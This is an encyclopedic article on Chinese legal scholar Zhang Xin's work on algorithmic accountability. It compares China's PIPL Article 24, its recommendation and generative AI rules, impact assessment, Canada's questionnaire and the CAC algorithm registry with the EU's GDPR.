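# Zhang Xin on algorithmic accountability and Chinese generative AI regulation

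## Zhang Xin's work and the Chinese rules it addresses

Zhang Xin (张欣) is a professor of law at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing. She writes on algorithmic accountability, meaning the arrangements that make people who build or use an algorithm explain it, answer for its effects and correct them. She began publishing articles on the subject in 2019, when China had few rules aimed at algorithms. Since 2021, China has adopted binding rules on personal data, recommendation feeds, synthetic media and chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led on most of them.

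These rules address programs that choose the news people see on their phones, set prices for shoppers and delivery times for couriers, and score applicants for credit. When such a program treats someone badly, that person usually cannot tell why, and often cannot tell whom to blame. Zhang's work is mostly about which rights the law should give the people affected, which duties it should put on operators, and whether either still works for generative AI.

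### Career

Zhang's interests were broader at first. In early 2018, while on leave from UIBE, where she was an assistant professor, she spent two months at the National University of Singapore. Her NUS Law profile, *Xin Zhang*, lists her interests as internet law (including online participation and legislation on autonomous vehicles), law and society, and legislation.

In November 2019 Zhang, by then executive director of UIBE's Research Center for Digital Economy & Legal Innovation, gave a talk at Harvard Law School on China's social credit system, a collection of national and local schemes that record and rate trustworthiness. According to UIBE Law's *Associate Professor Xin Zhang Gave a Lunch Talk at Harvard Law School* (2020), she divided social credit scoring into four steps: collecting credit information, turning it into scores, sorting and applying the scores, and attaching incentives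 to them. She described the result as a closed loop of scoring and feedback. Such scoring is a clear case of automated decision-making, the use of a program to evaluate people or make decisions about them. In December 2019 she published an article on a right to have such decisions explained.

Yang and Liu's *AI revolution* (2024), a *China Daily* feature of 1 January 2024, introduced her as an associate professor. In April 2025 she published *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* (2025) ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), a commentary for Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times*. She signed it as professor, doctoral supervisor and director of the UIBE centre, so she was promoted between those dates. Yang and Liu also quote Zhang Linghan, a different scholar with a similar name, at China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang Linghan works on many of the same questions and sat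 on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

### Algorithms, black boxes and responsibility

An algorithm is a set of instructions for a computer. Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the AI algorithmic black box"), adds the usual textbook features: it has inputs and outputs, its steps are unambiguous and finite in number, and it works.

Chinese law regulates particular uses of algorithms rather than algorithms in this general sense. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's 2021 data protection statute, covers programs that automatically analyse a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit standing and then make a decision. The CAC's 2021 provisions cover recommendation algorithms, the programs behind social media feeds, shopping platforms and navigation apps. Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie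 Endowment study, that the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in those provisions. They can apply to a simple ranking formula as well as to a neural network.

Chinese lawyers use the term "black box" for an algorithm that outsiders cannot inspect. Such algorithms make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm, because a claimant normally has to show what went wrong, who could have prevented it and how it led to the loss. If a bank's program refuses a loan, the fault may lie in records that a data broker supplied, in a design choice by the software firm, or in the cut-off that the bank picked. The applicant sees only the refusal. The bank may be keeping the details secret for commercial reasons, which a disclosure requirement would solve. It may also not know them, because nobody can easily trace how a model with a very large number of parameters reached one result, and disclosure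 helps much less with that problem.

Zhang's *生成式人工智能的算法治理挑戰與治理型監管* (2023) ("Generative AI: challenges for algorithm governance and governance-type regulation") puts transparency, fairness and accountability at the core of algorithm governance. For the loan applicant, transparency means that the bank has to reveal that a program made the decision and roughly how. Fairness means that the program must not disadvantage the applicant without good reason. Accountability means that an identifiable party has to answer for the refusal and correct it if it was wrong. A bank could meet any one of these demands and fail the others, for example by publishing a clear scoring rule that discriminates.

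Chinese scholars disagree about how much to rely on algorithmic transparency. Xu holds that complete transparency does not exist and that non-disclosure will remain the norm. On this view, the realistic aim is a short explanation of an algorithm's assumptions, limits, logic, type, function, designer, risks and any major changes to it. Shen goes further in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the principle of algorithmic transparency"), classing transparency as control in advance and finding it usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen prefers accountability after the event, with transparency in a supporting role.

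That seems right about the limits of publishing code, but it separates the two ideas too sharply. Holding an operator accountable afterwards requires some record of what the system did, and an operator who never has to explain anything has little reason to keep one.

### From single decisions to general-purpose models

Zhang published two articles on algorithms in 2019. "From algorithmic crisis to algorithmic trust" (从算法危机到算法信任) appeared in the *ECUPL Journal*, the law review of East China University of Political Science and Law. Huang (2025), writing on the legal nature of trust in algorithms, cites it among the more representative Chinese works on the subject. *演算法解釋權與演算法治理路徑研究* (2019) ("The right to explanation of algorithms and paths for algorithm governance") appeared in the December issue of the *Peking University Law Journal*. It deals with people's right to be told how an automated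 decision about them was reached, and its main foreign model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But in the abstract, Zhang calls the GDPR's right to explanation limited and weakened, and criticises its vague wording and narrow scope.

In 2021 she moved from single decisions to whole systems with an article on algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the harm an algorithm could do, made before use and repeated afterwards. She had already listed "algorithmic impact assessment" among the keywords of her 2019 article on explanation, where she credits the GDPR's assessment procedure with strengthening the weak individual right to explanation. That right has no effect until an injured person notices the problem and asks, whereas an assessment puts the work on the operator before anyone has complained.

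After ChatGPT appeared, Zhang turned to large language models, which can do many tasks instead of one. In an article in the May 2023 issue of *Modern Law Science*, she argues that their scale, number of parameters, ease of extension and range of uses put pressure on transparency, fairness and accountability all at once. She also argues that the EU, China and the United States had each designed their regulation for an earlier generation of AI. She told Yang and Liu more bluntly that generative AI "overturns the regulatory frameworks previously established based on narrow AI". As an alternative, she proposes "governance-type regulation" (治理型监管), with more open and coordinated regulatory powers, a mix of methods, and measures that are compatible with one another.

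*算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (2024) ("Types of algorithmic fairness and their institutional realisation"), also in the *Peking University Law Journal*, returns to algorithmic fairness, a problem that predates chatbots. Zhang separates fairness to individuals from fairness to groups, and fairness at the starting point from fairness in the process and in the outcome. These distinctions matter in practice. For example, a lender can treat applicants with identical files the same way and still refuse one group far more often, because the files reflect unequal histories. She assesses China's existing fairness norms against this scheme and finds them unsystematic, hard to apply, unbalanced and short of tools, with blind spots for both general-purpose and specialised AI.

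In her 2025 newspaper commentary, Zhang explains a speech that Xi Jinping gave to the Politburo and goes through the official goal of "safe, reliable, controllable" AI term by term. "Controllable", for instance, means that people keep the ability to intervene in a system, correct it and shut it down. She presents China's existing arrangements as achievements and names closer coordination of "soft" and "hard" law as the next step. She is more critical of the same body of rules in her law journal articles, which are better evidence of her own proposals.

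### The rules, in order

Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) report in *算法悖论与制度因应* ("The algorithm paradox and institutional responses") that 2021 is widely regarded as the first year of Chinese algorithm governance. Five instruments matter most for Zhang's work.

| Rule | Final text | In force | What it regulates | Zhang's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL | 20 August 2021 | 1 November 2021 | The handling of personal data, with automated decisions under Article 24 | Both 2019 articles came earlier |
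| Recommendation algorithm provisions | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Programs that select, rank or push content, set prices or schedule workers | Both 2019 articles came earlier; the 2021 article dates from the same year |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Algorithms that generate or alter text, images, audio or video | The 2023 article came about six months later |
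| Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in China | The 2023 article came about two months earlier |
| Labelling rules | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content | The 2024 article came earlier |

Zhang wrote about explanation well before the PIPL, but the E-Commerce Law of 2018 already required online sellers who personalised search results to offer an option that ignored the shopper's characteristics. Her 2023 article appeared before the Interim Measures, but debate over them had already begun because the CAC had released a strict draft on 11 April. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), describes the July text, which seven government bodies issued jointly, as a sharp turn towards innovation.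 The publication of Zhang's article between the two versions is not enough to connect it with the change.

Information control is a central aim of the recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI rules, though accountability scholarship can easily obscure this. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media back to a 2017 Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps, whose feeds threatened the Party's control over what people read. The parts of the recommendation provisions closest to Zhang's interests, such as a right to an explanation and limits on price discrimination, seem to have been added later, while officials and outsiders were still debating the text.

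China still has no general AI statute. *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), an essay from June 2026, records a commitment to do more research on AI legislation and move ahead with drafting.

### How scholars enter Chinese rule-making

Sheehan's 2024 study traces finished regulations back to the people and events behind them, and finds much less top-down command than outsiders tend to assume. In Sheehan's "policy funnel" model, an idea passes through four layers. Economic and social events create a demand for rules. Party ideology and Xi's priorities shape how officials understand the problem. Academics, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over remedies in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, ministries and Party bodies draft the text. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan thinks the world of ideas is often the most consequential.

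The clearest example concerns food couriers. Chinese labour sociologists had studied how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed riders to rush dangerously. In 2020 a magazine article that drew on their research went viral and caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC's recommendation rules had provisions on worker scheduling. The scholarship mattered, but it reached the regulator only through journalism and public anger. Companies use the same channel. Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it.

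There are also more direct routes. Some professors advise the regulator. Xiong Bingwan of Renmin University, for example, serves on CAC expert groups, according to the European Law Institute's *Bingwan Xiong*. University centres write memos for officials. One is Jia's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* ("Clarifying the logic of algorithm security and impact assessment"), no. 31 in a Tsinghua University series whose name means "reference for decision-making". Anyone may comment on a published draft. The CAC took comments on the draft recommendation provisions from 27 August to 26 September 2021, as Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) note in their translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*.

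It is hard to say how far Zhang has used any of these routes. A figure at the start of Sheehan's 2024 study lists four academics who shape the debate: Zhang Linghan, Liang Zheng, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Zhang Xin is not among them, though Sheehan offers the list only as a selection. Her work does fit one pattern in the study, that of Chinese scholars adapting ideas from abroad. She called for a Chinese version of the right to explanation in December 2019, and both the PIPL and the recommendation provisions contained one by the end of 2021. But the drafters could also have drawn on what Zhang Linghan published about the same right in 2018, or directly on the GDPR.

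## Rights of people affected by algorithms: explanation, refusal and equal treatment

Zhang's 2019 article called the GDPR's right to explanation too vague and too narrow. The European text bears out both complaints.

### The European model

*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) traces the European rule back to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which barred organisations from basing a significant decision on automated processing alone. Article 22 of the GDPR continues this rule by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Automated credit scoring is a standard example. A contract, a statute or the person's explicit consent can lift the restriction. If a contract or consent lifts it, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

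That list does not include an explanation. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and recitals guide interpretation but do not themselves create rights. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether these provisions together create a right to explanation. *Enslaving the Algorithm* treats Article 22 as mainly a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) cites Malgieri and Comandé for the opposite view, that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, or "legibility".

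The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the operator actually applied to their data. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) points out that Recital 63 gives trade secrets some protection, but that under official guidelines operators cannot use that protection to withhold the information altogether.

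The ruling answers much of Zhang's complaint about vagueness, a little over five years after she made it. Her complaint about scope is harder to answer, since Article 22 still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a bank may argue that a loan officer's signature is enough to avoid it. The right also matters only if people use it, and *Strengthening legal protection* notes that the 1995 rule was hardly used in practice.

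### What Article 24 of the PIPL adds

The first paragraph of Article 24 requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to keep the decision-making transparent and the results fair, and prohibits unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade. The second requires companies that use automated decisions for marketing or pushed content to offer a version that ignores the person's characteristics, or an easy way to decline. The third and last lets a person demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means.

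The Chinese text goes further than the European one on explanation. The right is in the body of the statute instead of a preamble. The word "solely" limits only the right to refuse, so a loan officer's signature should not defeat a request for an explanation. However, the paragraph contains no express right to put one's case or contest the result. It also does not specify what a bank must do after an applicant refuses an automated decision. Presumably a human then has to decide, and may well follow the score.

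EU and Chinese law also treat refusal differently. Wang Yuan (2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径* ("The legitimacy and realisation of the right to refuse fully automated decisions"), describes the EU rule as a general ban with exceptions. Wang argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is best understood as the operator's duty, whereas Chinese law gives the individual a claim to exercise. The difference matters most for people who do not know that a program decided their case, because a ban protects them anyway but they cannot use a right to refuse until they find out.

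Mei Ao and Li Zihong add the United States to the comparison in *免受自動化決策約束權的理論建構及中國方案* ("A theory of the right not to be bound by automated decisions, and a Chinese approach"). They write that the EU starts by granting the right, while the United States focuses on regulating unlawful uses of algorithms. In their account, China builds on the PIPL and leaves the rest to separate rules such as the recommendation provisions and the E-Commerce Law. They find that the Chinese arrangement is incomplete and lacks sufficient legal resources.

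Judges have had trouble with the last paragraph of Article 24. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who both work at the Changning District court in Shanghai, write in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* ("Judicial development and review of the rules on algorithm explanation") that the provision is vague and lacks detailed rules for applying it. In their view, this has left judicial review without a proper standard. They propose that a court work through four matters:

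- whether the decision had a major effect on the claimant;
- whether the content of the explanation is lawful and reasonable, and where its limits lie;
- how full an explanation the particular setting calls for;
- what liability follows under ordinary civil law.

This gives judges an order for their reasoning, but "major effect" still needs a definition. A refused mortgage would surely qualify, while a badly ranked job advert might not, even if it harms someone more in the long run.

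Liu Jiaming (2024), writing in the *Journal of Hunan Agricultural University*, notes that Article 24 leaves open who may ask for an explanation, how serious the effect must be and what the explanation must contain. Under Liu's proposal, only an identified person could ask a company for an explanation, and the company would owe a factual account of the algorithm. A wider circle of people with a connection to the decision could ask a public body, which might also have to give the reasoning behind the decision.

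Platforms fit neither category well, because they are private companies with considerable power over the people who depend on them. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作* ("Distinction and cooperation between public and private law in allocating the right to algorithm explanation"), treats them as a mixed case. Who may ask a platform for an explanation would depend on the private-sector test, but fundamental rights would also limit what the platform may do. More than four years after the PIPL took effect, then, it is still unsettled who holds the right. Zhang's complaint about the GDPR's wording also applies to the Chinese provision.

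### Can an explanation be given, and is it any use?

Shen argued against algorithmic transparency in 2019, the same year that Zhang's article on explanation appeared. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose an algorithm's source code, input data and outputs in advance. Such disclosure can be harmful. Airports use algorithms to pick passengers for extra checks, and an attacker who knew the selection rule could avoid being selected. After Google published the ranking criteria behind PageRank, its early search algorithm, spam sites used them to climb the results, and Google became steadily more secretive. Lenders also cite customers' privacy and their own trade secrets as reasons not to disclose.

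Shen doubts that disclosure produces understanding, even where it is possible. Most people cannot read code. Large systems consist of modules that interact unpredictably, and a model that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone studies the published version. A company can also bury the important material in irrelevant detail. Even experts miss flaws, as they did with Heartbleed, a security flaw that sat in open-source software for two years before anyone found it. And someone who has read the published rule still cannot tell whether the operator applied it in their case. Shen illustrates this with Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom a program called COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend.

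Shen's argument that certain algorithms are unknowable is weaker than it looks. Shen cites Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, which shows that no general procedure can answer non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every possible program. But the theorem does not prevent a bank from explaining one scoring model.

A bigger problem with using Shen against Zhang is that Shen's argument is mostly about publishing code beforehand, whereas Article 24 gives a person an explanation of a particular decision afterwards. Shen even counts explanation among the after-the-event tools, alongside audit, testing and redress, when discussing the principles issued in 2017 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. But the doubt that Loomis raised also applies to Article 24, because an applicant who receives a clear explanation cannot check that it describes what the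 bank's program did.

An Jincheng (2023) replies to Shen in *算法透明层次论* ("A layered theory of algorithmic transparency"). An argues that transparency does more than help to prove fault or improve a model. A borrower who learns why a bank refused a loan can adjust and apply again, and people care about the reasons for a decision as well as its result. An also thinks that exposure can discipline companies where legal liability fails, and gives the example of the delivery-time algorithm of Meituan, a food delivery platform. A claim over the pressure on couriers would have had difficulty meeting the legal conditions for liability, but Meituan disclosed and changed the algorithm to protect its public image. The example is awkward for a defender of legal rights, because press coverage brought about the disclosure and no courier had to invoke a right to explanation.

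An's technical argument is stronger. It separates information about a whole model, such as its parameters and overall logic, from information about one user's case. People can follow some models directly, including linear regressions and simple decision trees. For neural networks, researchers have developed methods that explain a decision after the model has made it. One is the counterfactual explanation, in which a bank, for example, changes an applicant's data slightly and runs the model again to see whether the decision changes. The bank can then tell the applicant that a somewhat higher income would have led to approval, without publishing any code. This explanation is useful to the applicant but partial, because several changes might have altered the decision and the bank chooses which one to mention.

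An then varies how binding each legal rule is according to what it requires. Operators could decline to publish source code or to adopt a more transparent design, so long as they gave a reason. They would have to tell people that an algorithm is making the decision, because this takes no special technology. The right to explanation falls between these, with strict procedure and flexible content. An compares it to a shareholder's right to inspect a company's books, where the shareholder asks in writing, the company must reply by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal, and either side can go to court if they disagree.

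Under this scheme, a bank would always have to say who controls the algorithm and what effects it has. It would normally also have to tell applicants why they got their result and what they could change to get a different one. It could withhold technical details of the model if it justified doing so. This seems the most practical answer to the judges' difficulty, because it gives a court something definite to check even when the judge cannot understand the model.

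American credit law offers some support for An's view that complexity is a poor excuse. The United States has no general right to explanation, but lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records, but the statutory duty stayed in place. Chinese regulators have been more hesitant about transparency in general. An points out that the draft recommendation provisions required it, but the final text of December 2021 only encourages it.

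### Decisions by government

A borrower rejected by one bank can apply to another, but a person fined through an automated government decision has no such alternative. China has no separate statutory scheme for automated administrative decisions. Wang Xixin, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, finds no national legislation that defines them, and describes the Chinese phrase for them as an academic term. The PIPL does bind state bodies, so scholars have tried to apply its Article 24 to these decisions.

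The 2025 article *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* ("Justifying and applying the right to refuse automated decisions in smart administration") calls the right to refuse, as drafted, crude and inflexible. It recommends widening the right's reach and defining "major effect", as a middle course between a flat ban on automated government decisions and a purely individual right. Zhang Qingbo, another legal scholar, is more concerned with procedure. *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-law risks of digitally empowered government regulation and responses to them", 2025) warns that automated enforcement can skip the stage at which an official hears the person's side. The system should therefore tell people their procedural rights and give them a chance to reply.

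An proposes the toughest remedy. If an agency used an algorithm to set a fine without saying so, the person fined could ask the agency, its superior or a court to annul the fine, and could then demand a human decision or a more transparent algorithm. An argues that compensation alone would not make up for the lost chance to choose another way of deciding, and that existing administrative law already allows annulment. Such a rule would give agencies a strong reason to disclose their algorithms, but someone would still have to discover an undisclosed algorithm before the fine could be challenged on this ground.

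### Fairness between individuals and between groups

People exercise the rights to explanation and refusal individually, so a pattern that shows up only across many decisions is easily missed. The types of fairness in Zhang's 2024 article can be used to describe such patterns.

In a hypothetical case, a lender receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B, and approves 50 from A and 30 from B. If Zhang's categories are read in their ordinary sense, each concerns a different aspect of this case.

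| Kind of fairness | What someone would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Individual | Whether two applicants with the same ability to repay get the same answer |
| Group | Whether the lender can justify approving 50% of A and only 30% of B |
| At the start | Whether the training data represent B properly, or reflect past exclusion from credit |
| In the process | Whether the model uses group membership, or a stand-in for it such as home address |
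| In the outcome | Whom the lender wrongly refused, and how many of them belong to each group |

The approval figures alone don't show whether the lender is acting unfairly. Suppose that 50 applicants from A and 30 from B would repay, and that the lender approved exactly those people. It has made no mistakes about individuals, yet the gap between the groups remains. If a regulator told it to approve 40 from each group, it would have to refuse ten people in A who would have repaid and lend to ten in B who would not. If instead 50 people in each group would repay, the lender has refused at least 20 creditworthy applicants from B, which few people would call fair by any definition. The lender may not know which situation it is in, because it only sees repayment records for the 80 people it approved.

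An explanation would partly help a refused applicant from B. She might learn that her credit history was too short and that two more years would have been enough. If the lender had used her group membership directly, an honest explanation should reveal that too. But she would not learn about the 50 and the 30. Even if all 70 refused applicants from B compared their explanations, they would need figures for group A to see a gap, and much more data to work out whether credit history was a proxy for something else.

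Article 24 requires fair results without specifying which of these kinds of fairness it means, which illustrates Zhang's complaint that China's fairness norms are hard to apply. She proposes making non-discrimination the minimum that every system must meet, as a point on which law, ethics and engineering can agree. This looks sensible given the arithmetic above. A regulator does not have to pick one correct measure of fairness to forbid a lender from disadvantaging people, without good reason, because of a listed characteristic.

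Zhang wants that list of protected characteristics to change over time and to differ between settings. Age, for instance, might be a legitimate factor in pricing life insurance but not in deciding who sees a job advert. She also wants a consistent and predictable framework for reviewing alleged discrimination, and impact assessments that examine both legality and necessity. American employment regulators have long used a predictable rule of thumb, treating a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The invented lender's ratio is 30 to 50, or three-fifths, so by that standard the lender would have to justify the difference.

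These remedies conflict slightly. A lender that trains a model this year cannot test it against a characteristic that is added to the list next year, so frequent changes would reduce the predictability that Zhang wants. Testing is also difficult in practice. To compare groups A and B, the lender has to know who belongs to which, and group membership is often sensitive information that data protection law discourages it from collecting.

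## Duties on those who run algorithms: impact assessment, audit, filing and standards

An applicant who is refused a loan cannot see how the lender treated other applicants, and the lender won't know whether it treats groups differently unless it compares them. The law can require it to do so. Zhang has written about assessment, audit and technical standards as duties the law could place on operators. China's best-known duty of this kind is a fourth, filing with the algorithm registry.

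### The case for combining instruments

The subtitle of Zhang's 2019 article on moving from algorithmic crisis to algorithmic trust refers to "diverse options" for governance and a path suited to China. Huang cites the article for two ways of checking an algorithm. One gives people rights over their data and relies on them to intervene in automated decisions. The other has an expert agency or another outside supervisor do the checking, because individuals often lack the skill and time. Huang also cites the article's later pages on technical reliability. These citations suggest that Zhang wanted several instruments to work side by side.

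Huang starts with the more basic question of what the law protects when it protects trust in algorithms, and rejects three answers. The first is the feeling of trust, which an operator could produce by hiding bad news. The second is good performance alone. People still distrust self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and Huang thinks this is because statistics don't show whose purposes a system serves. The third is trust in the rules that govern algorithms. Huang thinks this is a condition for trust in algorithms rather than a part of it, just as life needs sunlight but living things are made of proteins and nucleic acids.

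Huang proposes a relationship in which a user entrusts a task to a provider and the provider responds. The provider must be able to do the task and intend to serve the user's goal, and the user must have some way of knowing both. Huang's position on this last point is close to Zhang's. Operators should first give users easy access to direct evidence. Where that is too difficult or costly, they should open the system to experts, public audit and government supervision. These outside checks justify trust only if they are based on how the algorithm actually behaves.

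The idea of entrusting a task fits a navigation app user better than a loan applicant, who never asked the bank's program to do anything. But the condition about outside checks is a useful test for every duty discussed below, because a certificate or filing number can reassure people without showing whether a system is fair. Heavy use is also weak evidence of trust. Xu and Cheng found in a large survey that Chinese users' behaviour often conflicts with their stated worries about algorithms, and Huang points out that people with no alternative rely on a system rather than trust it.

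### Zhang's 2021 proposal for impact assessment

In the abstract of her 2021 article, Zhang treats algorithms as a form of social power. A platform that ranks shops or a bank that scores borrowers distributes opportunities much as a public authority does, but without the hearings and appeals that constrain one. Impact assessment is meant to check that power across the whole system.

Zhang draws on American and Canadian practice and names technical architecture, dimensions of impact, and accountability as the three supports for an assessment regime. A lender, for example, might record what data and model it uses, estimate whom the model will wrongly refuse and how badly that will hurt them, and name the person who must correct errors, so that the assessment does more than describe the system.

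For China, she proposes combining firms' internal assessments with external ones and giving firms incentives to take part. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, observes that assessment depends on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. External assessors would therefore miss a lot without the firm's involvement, but there is also a strong case for including them, because firms have a motive to find nothing wrong with their own systems. Incentives matter because a firm that expects only trouble from an honest assessment will write a bland one.

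Jia distinguishes three models that such a regime could follow, each with a weakness:

- **Environmental impact assessment** demands more scrutiny for bigger effects, wide public participation and a comparison with alternatives. The AI Now Institute in New York used it as the model for a 2018 framework for public agencies. It is cumbersome, and full publication can expose trade secrets.
- **The GDPR's data protection impact assessment** treats regulator and operator as partners and lets the operator decide whether to publish. With so little outside scrutiny, the regulator may end up serving the firms it supervises.
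- **A fixed questionnaire**, which Canada uses, is easy to apply. But a list can miss risks that nobody foresaw, and officials who tick set answers may learn little from doing so.

Zhang combines internal and external assessment, apparently to keep the cooperation of the GDPR model while reducing the risk of capture. Zhang does not specify who the external assessors should be or who pays them, which would largely determine how independent they are.

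Articles 55 and 56 of China's PIPL already require operators to assess the effects on people before using personal information for automated decisions, and to keep the report for at least three years. Practice has been narrower. The 2022 article *欧盟数据保护影响评估制度及其镜鉴* ("The EU's data protection impact assessment and its lessons") finds that China's established security assessment for personal information concentrates on what happens to people after a leak, while the EU version concentrates on protecting their rights. An assessor focused on leaks could easily overlook an unfair loan refusal.

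In *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* ("Practical approaches to algorithmic impact assessment"), Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi (2024) of CAICT, a government-affiliated research academy, complain that assessments cover too wide a range of algorithms and use opaque methods. They propose sorting systems by an initial estimate of risk and concentrating on complex machine-learning models in use. Assessors would then examine the input data, goals, results and safeguards, and how the operator responds when people exercise their rights.

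### A worked example: Canada's questionnaire

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they buy or use a program for administrative decisions. Jia, writing in 2024, counts more than 80 questions in the assessment, on matters such as the business process, the data and the model's logic. The questions measure both the risk and what the department has done to reduce it. The department publishes the result, and the government reviews the questionnaire every two years.

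The answers on risk produce a raw score, as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The final score puts the system in one of four levels, which determine the department's duties. As of 2024, the scheme worked roughly as follows.

| Level | Final score | Expected effect on people | Main consequences |
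|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The program may decide alone |
| 2 | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The program may decide alone, but experts must review the system |
| 3 | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | Expert review, and a human must make the final decision |
| 4 | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | As for level 3, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

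An imaginary program for deciding benefit claims might have a raw score of 55%, which would put it in level 3, where an official has to make every final decision. If the department can show enough consultation, testing and record-keeping, the deduction brings the score below 50% and the program into level 2, where it may decide claims by itself.

The deduction gives the department a reason to take precautions, which is the kind of incentive Zhang wants for firms. It also gives the department a reason to describe those precautions generously, since the department fills in the questionnaire itself. Publishing the answers helps, because outsiders can dispute implausible ones. The deduction does not change the effect of a wrong refusal on a claimant, even if good precautions make such refusals rarer.

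Canada's directive binds government departments, which have to follow Treasury Board rules. Most of the algorithms Zhang writes about belong to companies, so a Chinese version of the tool would also need either a statute or rewards that companies value.

### China's algorithm registry

China requires certain providers to register information about their algorithms with the internet regulator, a process called algorithm filing (算法备案). The requirement began with the recommendation provisions in March 2022. Liu Tianlong (2025) describes it in detail in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* ("Problems and improvements in the filing duty of recommendation service providers").

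A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means that it could influence what many people think or bring them to act together. Under the recommendation provisions, a developer that offers no service of its own does not have to file. The deep synthesis provisions cover both the providers of synthetic media services and the companies that supply them with the technology. The registry covers five types of algorithm: those that generate content, push personalised items, rank and select, filter search results, or schedule and dispatch.

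The provider files online within ten working days of starting the service, giving its name, the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) analyse the registry's user manual and find that the form requires much more. Companies must list every open-source and self-built dataset used for training, with its source, and declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also upload a "security self-assessment" as a PDF, but do not appear to hand over source code.

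The regulator then checks that the file is complete, and has 30 working days to accept it, issue a number and publish an entry. The provider must show the number on its website or app, with a link to the public information.

The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Liu Tianlong reports that the total for deep synthesis alone had reached 940 by April 2024. The CAC has released further batches since. The entries give little detail, and most of the first batch were a single page with six short answers. According to Sheehan and Du, Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list describes a formula that adds search, discussion and sharing popularity, then multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. They remark that an outsider could have more or less guessed this.

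The public half of the registry falls well short of Huang's condition, because a user who follows the link learns that the company has filed but almost nothing about how the algorithm treats people. The confidential half may be better, but its value depends on how well the officials who read it understand it. Sheehan and Du mention a report that ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

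#### Whom the registry misses

The test for filing concerns public opinion, so a bank's credit-scoring model normally falls outside it, even if it refuses many people. Even in the media, the rules concentrate on recommendation and deep synthesis and leave out other newsroom algorithms, as the 2024 article *论新闻生产算法影响评估机制的构建* ("An impact assessment mechanism for news production algorithms") points out. The test is also unclear in borderline cases. Liu Tianlong notes that the provisions never define their two key phrases, so companies have to rely on a list from an older rule on security assessments, which includes forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming.

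The registry therefore does little for the people Zhang mostly writes about. In her 2024 article on fairness, two years after filing began, she still lists a lack of governance tools among the faults of China's fairness norms and calls for impact assessment instead. Sheehan and Du's comparison of the registry with "model cards" supports her. Model cards are short summaries that some AI developers publish, and they often compare a model's performance across demographic groups. The registry emphasises security and lets the government judge what counts as a risk.

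#### What a filing is in law

Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of filing, and Liu Tianlong sets out four positions. Filing may be a licence in disguise, because a provider cannot lawfully continue operating without it. It may be an official confirmation that others can rely on. It may be only a notice to the regulator. Or it may be a "factual act", which collects and stores information without changing anyone's rights.

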